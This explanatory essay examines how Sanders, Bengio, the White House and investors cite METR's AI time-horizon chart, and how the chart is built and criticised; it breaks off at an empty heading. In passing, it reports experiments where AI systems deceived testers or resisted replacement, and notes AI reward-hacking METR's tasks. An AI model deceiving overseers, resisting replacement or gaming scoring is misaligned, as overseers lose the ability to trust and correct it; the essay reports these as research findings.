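# How fragile are AI policy arguments that rest on one famous trend chart?

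## What policy arguments rest on a single AI trend chart?

On February 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate in his speech *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. He ended by announcing a bill to ban the development of new AI data centers. The doubling figure came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's chart of the trend is probably the best-known picture of AI progress, and advocates, officials and investors use it to argue for very different things.

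METR published the chart in March 2025. Each point is one AI system, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis. The time horizon is the length of software task that the system completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. If the trend held, the paper said, AI systems would within five years do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The time horizon is an indicator, a measured quantity that stands in for AI capability, which nobody can measure directly. The chart has become iconic in that people cite it as shorthand for a whole argument.

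The METR figure took up about one sentence of Sanders's speech. He also said four AI companies were spending about $670 billion on data centers that year. He cited a Stanford study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. And he read out predictions by executives, including Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

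The METR figure is the speech's only measurement of what AI systems can do. Of the speech's other evidence, spending is an input, and companies sometimes spend heavily on things that disappoint. Employment among young programmers can fall for several reasons, and the executives were making forecasts about products they sell. The passages on jobs, electricity use and the concentration of wealth would still stand without the METR figure.

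### How to read the trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers compare AI systems. Most benchmarks yield a percentage, but METR converts the results of its benchmark, which had grown to 228 tasks by 2026, into human working time. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) consider this conversion the chart's key idea in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An hour of work is easier for most people to interpret than a score of 62 percent on a coding test.

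The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of seven months, a time horizon of one hour becomes two hours after seven months and four hours after fourteen. Over a year, it grows about 3.3-fold. This growth is exponential, meaning the quantity grows by the same factor over equal periods, so the absolute gains keep increasing.

METR's familiar version of the chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor. The distance from one minute to two minutes is the same as the distance from one hour to two hours. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. On an ordinary axis, the same data look almost flat for years and then rise sharply. Both versions are correct, but a reader of the ordinary one may think that something sudden happened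 in the last year or two, while a reader of the logarithmic one may not notice how large the recent gains are.

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that indicates how far chance could have moved it. Statisticians build a 95 percent interval by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's doubling time for the period after 2023 as about 129 days, shorter than the figure Sanders used, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days. According to METR's forum version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the researchers produced the shaded band on the original chart by repeatedly resampling task families, individual tasks and attempts at random from their data and recalculating the result. The band therefore covers chance in the selection of tasks and attempts, but not an error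 that affects the whole collection, such as tasks that suit AI systems better than ordinary office work does.

### From test results to a policy

An argument of this type has six steps. Testers record which tasks AI systems complete, turn the results into a measured quantity, and fit a trend to it. Then someone extrapolates the trend, argues that AI at the projected level would have a certain consequence, and proposes a policy in response. METR's paper stops at the extrapolation, and other people usually add the claim about consequences and the policy proposal.

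Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, presented the whole sequence to officials on September 3, 2025. He was speaking at the annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system. His slides, *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), put METR's curve above a one-line extrapolation to human level within five years. They then described experiments in which AI systems deceived their testers or resisted replacement, and closed with a call for international treaties.

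| Step | Bengio, September 2025 | Sanders, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | AI systems' attempts at METR's software tasks | The same |
| Measured quantity | Time horizon | "Length of tasks" AI can complete |
| Trend | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every seven months |
| Extrapolation | Human level within five years | None |
| Consequence | Misuse, loss of control, concentration of power | Mass job loss, loss of control, strain on electricity supply |
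| Policy | Treaties, technology to verify them, research on safer AI | A ban on new data centers |

Sanders did not extrapolate the trend and said only that Congress was far behind and did not have much time, so he has no date to defend. But he did not explain how a doubling in task length leads to the loss of nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, a figure he took from a report he had released as ranking member of a Senate committee. He also left out two important qualifications: METR's tasks are software tasks, and "can complete" means success in half of the attempts.

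Bengio gave a date, and he predicted more than METR had. METR projected that AI would complete a large fraction of software tasks that take days or weeks, which is well short of human level in general. Bengio was more careful in a recorded talk on the same theme, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He explained the logarithmic axis, and he cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball and that the study covers one particular family of tasks. The slide for the European officials included neither caveat, though he may have given them aloud.

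### What a policy needs from the chart

Policies differ in which of four claims they require: that AI capability is rising, that it is rising at a given rate, that it will reach a given level by a certain date, and that AI at that level would be harmful.

A government can justify setting up a testing institute, or making developers report their test results, if AI capability is rising at all. Sanders's complaint about Congress depends on how fast capability is rising, because a legislature falls behind only when the technology moves faster than the legislature does. Bengio's treaties would take years to negotiate, so his case also depends on when AI reaches a given capability.

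Claims about dates are the most delicate, as simple arithmetic makes clear. If the best system's time horizon is now H₀ and the doubling time is d, the wait until the time horizon reaches some longer value H is

wait = d × log₂(H / H₀)

where log₂ counts the number of doublings between the two values. From one hour to a 40-hour working week is 5.3 doublings. That takes about 37 months at seven months per doubling, and about 23 months at 129 days per doubling. An error in the doubling time thus stretches or shrinks the whole wait. An error in the starting level does less damage: if the true level today is half of the measured one, the date moves back by one doubling time and no more.

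Two published forecasts that draw on METR's work differ by three years on when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will handle year-long tasks. The venture capital firm Sequoia, in its January essay *2026*, extended METR's seven-month doubling trend and expected agents to handle a full day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. The writer foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, put year-long tasks in 2031. Sequoia started from agents that work reliably for about 30 minutes, while foxphilip started from METR's estimate of 12 hours for the best system, at a 50% success rate. The second starting point is 24 times the first, a difference of about four and a half doublings, or two years and eight months at seven months each. That would account for most of the gap between the forecasts.

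METR's data provide no evidence about harm. Anyone who argues that a long time horizon is dangerous must add other evidence, as Bengio did with his experiments on deception. So people who agree about the trend can still disagree completely about what to do.

### The same doubling in the case for building faster

A month before Sanders spoke, the Trump administration had used the same number to support nearly the opposite policy. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a January paper arguing for American dominance in AI, government economists stressed that many measures of AI were doubling every few months. One was task length, which was doubling every seven months, as AI News reported in *White House predicts AI growth with comparison industrial and artificial intelligence revolutions*.

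In April the material became a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) plots METR's data in its own chart, on a linear axis from zero to six hours, so the curve climbs steeply at the right-hand edge. The economists were fairly careful with it. The chart's title specifies software engineering tasks and a 50 percent success rate, and just before the chart they acknowledge that AI agents at the time struggled with long sequences of actions and could not carry out substantial projects alone. The chapter ends with the administration's program of deregulation and faster data center construction.

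The economists' chapter also depends less on METR's chart than Sanders's speech does, because the chart is one of more than a dozen exhibits. The others include figures on investment, company revenue, business adoption, the falling price of AI output, and the computing power used to train AI systems, which had grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

Sanders and the White House agree that AI is advancing very fast but disagree about whether that is a threat to workers or a source of national power. A more accurate estimate of the doubling time would not resolve that disagreement.

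### Who else has used it

Bengio has used the trend repeatedly. In a TED talk for a general audience, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI and a Safer Path*, he presented the seven-month doubling as his reason for worrying most about AI systems that plan and act. His December 2025 TIME article, *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, says that the capabilities of AI models have been growing exponentially and links those words to METR's paper. It then calls for "both policy and technical solutions". METR's result is about software tasks, but the article uses it to support a claim about capabilities in general, and readers have to follow the link to learn the difference.

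*The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, presented the time horizon as a clear and intuitive way to help everyone understand the technology's risks. The explainer by foxphilip goes further, suggesting that an overworked policymaker with time for only one indicator should arguably choose this one. It also describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio leads for about 30 governments.

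Investors read the chart as good news. Sequoia called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and told founders to plan accordingly. Foundation Capital, another venture firm, included METR's chart in *Software, meet your new user*, an essay on the opportunities for software companies.

The fullest press account is Kevin Roose's April 2026 New York Times article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Roose found that technology optimists cited the chart as a sign that human-level AI was near, while people worried about AI safety cited it as a sign of catastrophe. He noted that METR doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

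### Use is easier to document than influence

These speeches, slides and essays show that people used the chart. Showing that it had influence would also require evidence that someone made a different decision because of it.

Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart "helped catalyze" advocacy for a slowdown, including by Bengio and Sanders. They cite no evidence for this, and in Bengio's case the dates fit badly. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Bengio was among the people who in 2023 called on AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work for at least six months. METR's chart came out two years later. In his talk, Bengio attributes his change of mind to the release of ChatGPT and to love for his children and grandchild, whose future he had begun to think about. He seems to have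 used the chart as a good argument for a position he already held.

The text of Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is the best evidence of what his proposal rests on. Its "findings", the facts that Congress gives as its reasons for a bill, are filled with statements by executives and scientists. They include an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They leave out the METR figure that gave Sanders's speech its sense of speed, and they cite no other measurement of capability. The moratorium would end once Congress passed laws on federal review of AI products before release, on workers' share of the gains, and on electricity bills and the environment. Neither its start nor its end depends on a time horizon.

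In *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), carried by PBS, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez still introduced a House version on June 24, which her office announced in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The case that the chart influenced the White House is no stronger, because the chart illustrates a policy the administration had already adopted. President Trump signed the order to speed up data center permits in July 2025, half a year before the economists' January paper, and the White House chapter does not connect that decision to METR's work.

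Roose wrote, in an article reprinted by The Star, that it may be only a slight exaggeration to credit the chart with holding up the global stock market. He also quoted Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, who called METR's evaluations "hugely influential". Both follow the industry closely and may be right, but the article doesn't trace any particular investment to the chart. Sequoia's essay comes closest to doing so, though it documents a sales pitch to founders and doesn't mention a funding decision.

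### The comparison with climate measurement

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has made perhaps the most thoughtful case for wanting a chart like this. In a February 2026 essay, he compared it to the Keeling Curve, the long-running record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. As Nguyen and Fithian summarize his argument, that record revealed a rapid rise and oriented global climate strategy, and the time-horizon chart could do the same for AI risks. Steinhardt argues that governments cannot prepare for a threshold unless they see it coming. AI agents that work unsupervised for a week pose different problems from agents that manage a few minutes, so it helps to know roughly when to expect the week-long ones.

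Steinhardt admits that climate researchers had an easier time choosing what to measure, because science had established the causal chain from emissions to warming. Science has not established such a chain from AI task length to damage. Nguyen and Fithian add that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity that instruments measure directly, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the tasks chosen and the model fitted to the results.

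Some people in AI safety doubt that the chart has done the public much good. They reply to Steinhardt that AI companies and investors gain from automation and can act on such news immediately, while the public bears much of the risk and can do little with the information. They also point to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers came to treat it as a schedule and invested to keep up, which helped make it true. A famous curve of AI progress might have the same effect, and Roose reported that OpenAI and Anthropic compete over their time-horizon scores.

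The critics are right that investors were enthusiastic about the chart, but their claim that it sped up AI development is much weaker. By the White House economists' figures, training compute had been growing about fourfold a year for some fifteen years before METR published the chart, and companies had plenty of other reasons to keep going. Steinhardt's hope has also partly come true, because officials in Washington and Europe did see the measurement. But it didn't show them which policies to pursue. The record of rising carbon dioxide came with a physical explanation of why the rise was bad, which METR's chart lacked.

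### Two kinds of fragility

An argument that rests on one chart can fail in two ways. The first is that its conclusion loses its evidence. If researchers found that METR's tasks were so unlike ordinary work that the trend held for little beyond those tasks, Sequoia's forecast that agents will do a century of expert work by 2037 would have almost no support. This can be called evidential fragility, and its extent depends on which of the four claims the argument needs and what other support each has.

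In the second case, rhetorical fragility, the conclusion is still supported, but people stop believing it because they think a flaw in the chart refutes everything argued from it. This fragility depends less on the quality of the evidence than on how closely people associate the conclusion with the chart, and it grows with the chart's fame.

The reception of another METR study suggests how this might happen. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had actually made them 19 percent slower. According to The Star's article, AI skeptics took the result as proof that the revolution in coding was mostly hype. But the trial measured how much AI tools helped people, while the time horizon concerns what AI systems do alone, so both results could be correct. METR later estimated that the tools were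 by then probably making developers about 20 percent faster. The trial exposed no flaw in the chart, so this is not quite a case of rhetorical fragility, but the skeptics similarly judged the whole subject from one result.

Sanders's proposal depends little on METR's trend but may be quite vulnerable to attacks on it. The bill's findings would stand even if the trend no longer held. An opponent could still quote the speech, attack its only measurement of capability and invite the Senate to dismiss the rest. The policymaker foxphilip imagines, who has time for only one indicator, would face both problems, because that person would have no other evidence and no easy way to judge whether the attack was sound.

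## How is the METR time-horizon chart made?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. METR collects software tasks and times skilled people on them. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR estimates how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR plots this time horizon against the date the developer announced the system.

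### The tasks

The March 2025 version has 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 of them, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, each of which METR rates at eight hours. The other 66 are "software atomic actions", single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

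| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to a new format, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

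The very short tasks let the chart reach back to 2019. GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, and the researchers assumed that the weaker GPT-2 would have done the same. Without tasks that take a few seconds, neither system would have a measurable time horizon. The task writers created these tasks before seeing how any AI system performed on them, to avoid biasing the results. But few tasks take between about 15 seconds and four minutes, which limits how well METR can measure time horizons in that range.

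Every task is self-contained and comes with clear instructions, and a program scores the result. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run thousands of attempts, but it tends to exclude work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It added 73 tasks and dropped 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also fixed confusing instructions, faulty scoring and tasks that were easy to "reward-hack", which means getting the score without doing the intended work.

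### Timing the people

The human baseline for a task is the time people took to complete it. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems while METR recorded their screens. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's employees did the tasks that take seconds, using a web application that timed them precisely. For the 2025 version, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

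METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Completion times tend to differ by multiples, and a single slow attempt distorts the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the AI systems' results better. Critics have objected to discarding the failed attempts, among other things.

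RE-Bench instead gave people a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. The average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours became the pass mark for AI systems.

Some tasks have no usable human timing, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. The 2025 version had 21 such tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share in the current version at 29 percent of 228 tasks, or about 66. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR has them for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the latest time horizons literally. Cotra writes that the long tasks are few and more often have "guesstimated" times, so the estimates for the newest systems are much noisier than those of 2025.

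### Testing the AI systems

A language model by itself only produces text, so METR runs it inside a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer, returns the results and lets the model continue until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. The same system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR repeats each task. The 2025 paper reports about eight attempts per task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart and explains the method, reports six.

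Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. METR then uses software and staff to check for reward hacking, and reviewers change an attempt's score if they find it. The process takes at least one to two weeks for each system. METR doesn't test every release, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

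### From results to a time horizon

METR now has, for each AI system, a long list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. It fits a curve to them, using this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes, and p is the system's probability of success. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. a is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR estimates a and b by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

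METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so nine small variations on a crossword puzzle count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The 50% time horizon follows from the formula. At a probability of 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0, so a = b × log₂(t), and the time horizon is 2^(a/b). If a system has a = 5.4 and b = 0.6, then a/b is 9 and its 50% time horizon is 2⁹ = 512 minutes, or about eight and a half hours.

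For the 80% time horizon, the odds are 4 and the log-odds about 1.386. That gives log₂(t) = (5.4 − 1.386) / 0.6, or about 6.69, which corresponds to about 103 minutes. The same system can therefore have a time horizon of more than eight hours or of less than two, depending on how reliable it has to be. The curve for this imaginary system looks like this:

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
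|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3.6 | 97% |
| 32 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 128 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 512 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 2,048 minutes (34 hours) | −1.2 | 23% |

The example is realistic in this respect. Kwa and colleagues found that real systems' 80 percent time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent ones, but that the two doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 and 207 days. Choosing 50 percent therefore has a large effect on the level (the value for one AI system) but very little on the slope (how fast values rise from one release to the next). At that rate, time horizons grow fivefold in about 16 months, so if the trend holds, the best systems will reach 80 percent on tasks of a given length about that long after they reach 50 percent.

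Many employers would want a success rate closer to 99%. In the example, the 99% time horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR does not report this figure because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

### What a time horizon does not mean

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, discusses the meaning of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. On METR's curve for this system, the success rate is 50% for tasks that take a skilled person that long. The figure measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the system can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR, so the system might well finish such a task within an hour or two.

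A model's chance of success on a particular task as long as its time horizon may be close to zero or close to 100 percent, rather than 50 percent. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

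A time horizon also doesn't show that an AI system can do all work of a given length. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR has found different time horizons in other fields. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and working toward goals that a program can't score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment, and found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict. None of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16, and the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

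The human times also come from people who are new to the project. In a small test on METR's own code, one repair took the code's maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster, so an AI system with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do everything that employee does in a working day.

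Finally, a doubled time horizon does not make a system twice as good, although a British radio station's news report, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), describes the trend that way. If the time horizon in the worked example doubled to 1,024 minutes and b stayed the same, the chance of success would rise from 50 to 65 percent on a 512-minute task and from 97 to about 98.5 percent on an eight-minute task. Such misreadings seem to be common. MIT Technology Review wrote that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

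### Fitting the trend line

To find the trend, METR takes the logarithm of each leading system's time horizon and fits a straight line to these values by ordinary least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. METR fitted the original line to 12 systems released from 2019 to 2025 and found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or just under seven months.

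METR estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the dates come in only when METR plots the points, so the exponential growth is a finding, not an assumption of the method. The exponential trend accounts for at least 96 percent of the variation in the logarithms of the time horizons. Kwa and colleagues also plotted a linear trend and a hyperbola, but both fitted poorly.

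The shaded band comes from a resampling method called a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times and got a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time.

This procedure treats the human times as exact, although many of them come from a few attempts or from an estimate. In November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler added that uncertainty to METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The intervals around individual time horizons became 14 percent wider, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

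The slope is also more certain than the level in METR's own results. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, whereas the interval for the doubling time extends only about 19 percent to either side. This is because errors in the estimates for different systems tend to go in the same direction. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, all the points would be too high, but the line through them would have about the same slope.

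The January revision showed the limits of this argument. With the new set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Shifts like these made the trend line since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### Doubling times as yearly growth

With a doubling time of d months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 therefore raises the yearly growth from 3.3-fold to about tenfold. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth, so modest-looking differences in doubling time matter a great deal. METR's announcement of the revision includes these estimates, to which the last column adds the yearly growth:

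| Period | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is slightly shorter than the paper's 207 days because it includes systems released later in 2025. The revised tasks give almost the same result, but METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The recent periods contain fewer systems, and Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their own estimate for 2024 and 2025, which used seven. People who say that time horizons grow tenfold a year and people who say threefold may both be quoting METR correctly, for different periods.

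### What makes the chart memorable

Much of the chart's appeal comes from its familiar unit, human time, which can be used to measure both a system that can barely pick out a file name and one that can write a complex program. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's data, calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks. It also takes the strikingly clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

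The nearly straight line also helps, because a reader can follow it without knowing anything about logistic regression. People share the chart widely as a screenshot, usually calling it "the METR graph". Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* quotes the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who described METR's benchmark as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. A screenshot may be the only part of the evidence those people have seen, and it leaves out most of the qualifications above.

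A straight line is also easy to extend, and a time horizon can keep growing from hours to days and weeks, whereas a percentage score stops at 100. Kwa and colleagues extended the line to one month of work, or 167 working hours. They reasoned that a new employee needs about that long to become useful, and that a system with such a time horizon could transform society even at 50 percent reliability. Their central estimate for when AI would reach it was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, they expected it in 2027 or even late 2026.

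The researchers noted that their interval doesn't account for whether the trend would change or whether it would hold for real work, the two things they were most unsure about. Neither the original nor the revised tasks can confirm such a forecast. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the revised set, and a working month is about ten times that. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer tasks, as Newsroom America reported.

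## Which methodological attacks on the chart succeed?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which Transformer published in early 2026, is the broadest attack on METR's chart and concludes that the chart "cannot be saved". Other critics have criticized single steps in the method, and several analysts, some of them at METR, have recalculated the results in different ways.

Some criticisms of the chart concern the level of the time horizons, while others concern the slope, the extension of the line into the future, or the chart's construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what people say it measures. A real flaw can be harmless for a particular use, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high still shows correctly how much weight someone has gained.

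### Are the human times too long?

Witkin focuses on how METR collected its human times. The 140 people who attempted the HCAST tasks, the largest part of the task collection, came mainly from METR employees' professional networks. They produced about three successful attempts per task. Witkin is right that so small a group, recruited this way, can't represent software engineers in general. It is harder to say how far off the times are. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

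METR also paid these people $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin argues that this rewarded slow work. Only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. Suppose the rate is $60 an hour and the average time on a task is two hours. The speed bonus is then two hours' pay, or $120. If three people have equal chances of winning it, it is worth $40 to each of them on average, while an extra hour on the task is worth $60. So there was an incentive to work slowly, but Witkin has no direct evidence that anyone acted on it, and METR was recording their screens.

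METR's own review of 50 recordings, which Witkin cites, suggests that routine steps delayed people. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

In METR's small test on its own code, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. Witkin takes this as near-proof that METR's human times are inflated. Whether they are depends on what the times are used for. An outsider is the fairer comparison for judging an AI system's skill, because the system is also new to the code. But claims about job losses mostly rest on the assumption that AI can replace experienced employees, and for that purpose METR's time horizons are much too long.

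Some errors make the chart understate time horizons. METR excludes people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Thomas Kwa, one of the chart's main authors, acknowledges in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, that counting failures would lengthen these estimates. METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, time horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

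The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the chart probably understates the rate of progress, because METR demands the same success rate at every task length. People fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI system could match them on those tasks while succeeding less than half the time. The post predicted that AI, measured against people's success rates, would reach human level on software tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 with a stronger set of human baselines.

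### What a wrong level costs

If the time METR records for humans to complete each task were ten times too long, a task recorded as ten hours would really take one, and every time horizon would fall to a tenth of its value. A factor of ten is log₂(10) = 3.32 doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI systems would reach any given task length about 13 months later than the chart implies.

The slope does not change at all. Time horizons of one, two and four hours become 6, 12 and 24 minutes, which still double at each step. The same calculation works for other errors:

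| Error in every human time | Delay at a four-month doubling time | Delay at a seven-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (typical difference between people) | 5 months | 8 months |
| 5-fold (smallest gap between maintainers and contractors) | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10-fold | 13 months | 23 months |
| 18-fold (largest gap) | 17 months | 29 months |

METR has used this argument in its own defense. In a passage Witkin quotes, its researchers wrote that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, AI agents would in under a decade do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. That reply is fair for a deadline as loose as a decade, but it gives less support to Sequoia, whose forecast of AI doing a full day of expert work is for 2028.

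### When the slope is wrong too

Witkin had often heard the reply that only the chart's level is wrong, and he answers that the errors vary by task. Specialists might finish the long tasks in a fraction of the recorded time but the short ones only a little faster. The true times would then be closer together than the recorded ones, and AI systems would be improving more slowly than the chart suggests.

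If, for example, a task's true time varies as its recorded time to the power 0.7, then the true time grows by a factor of only 2^0.7, or 1.62, when the recorded time doubles. Doubling the true time takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 recorded doublings, so a seven-month doubling time becomes ten months. Yearly growth falls from 3.3-fold to 2.3-fold. The time horizon then takes 74 months rather than 52 to grow from one hour to a working month, or 167 hours. This error delays later dates by more, unlike an error in the level, which delays every date by the same amount.

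The example works only if the error in METR's task times is large and very regular. If METR's time for one-minute tasks is right, a task it lists at eight hours would actually have to take about 75 minutes. METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so its times for the longest tasks would have to be inflated about 16 times as much as its times for the shortest.

In his note for METR, Kwa uses this wide range to argue that even an error that grew with task length would not change the doubling time much. He is right about the long-run trend if the error is moderate. If the longest tasks were inflated three times as much as the shortest, the doubling time would rise from the original 207 days to about 235.

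The argument is weaker for recent years because the range of time horizons is narrower. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours, or 180 times as long. The same threefold error would lengthen the doubling time over that range from 131 days to about 166. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a related warning that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a systematic error in those estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

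It isn't clear that the error runs in the direction Witkin's argument requires. Reading instructions takes up a larger share of a ten-minute task than of an eight-hour one, so it inflates the measured times of short tasks more and makes the chart understate the rate of progress. Newcomers also learn a project's code as they work, so the maintainers' advantage probably shrinks on longer tasks. But METR's longest recorded times are probably too long, for a statistical reason discussed below.

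In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the most direct test so far, the doubling time stayed within 10 percent even when the levels changed a great deal. The analyst notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that can't be tested with METR's published data. This would make hard tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional, so true growth would be faster than measured. Witkin's answer is therefore logically valid, but no one has shown that the errors follow the pattern it requires.

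### Public solutions

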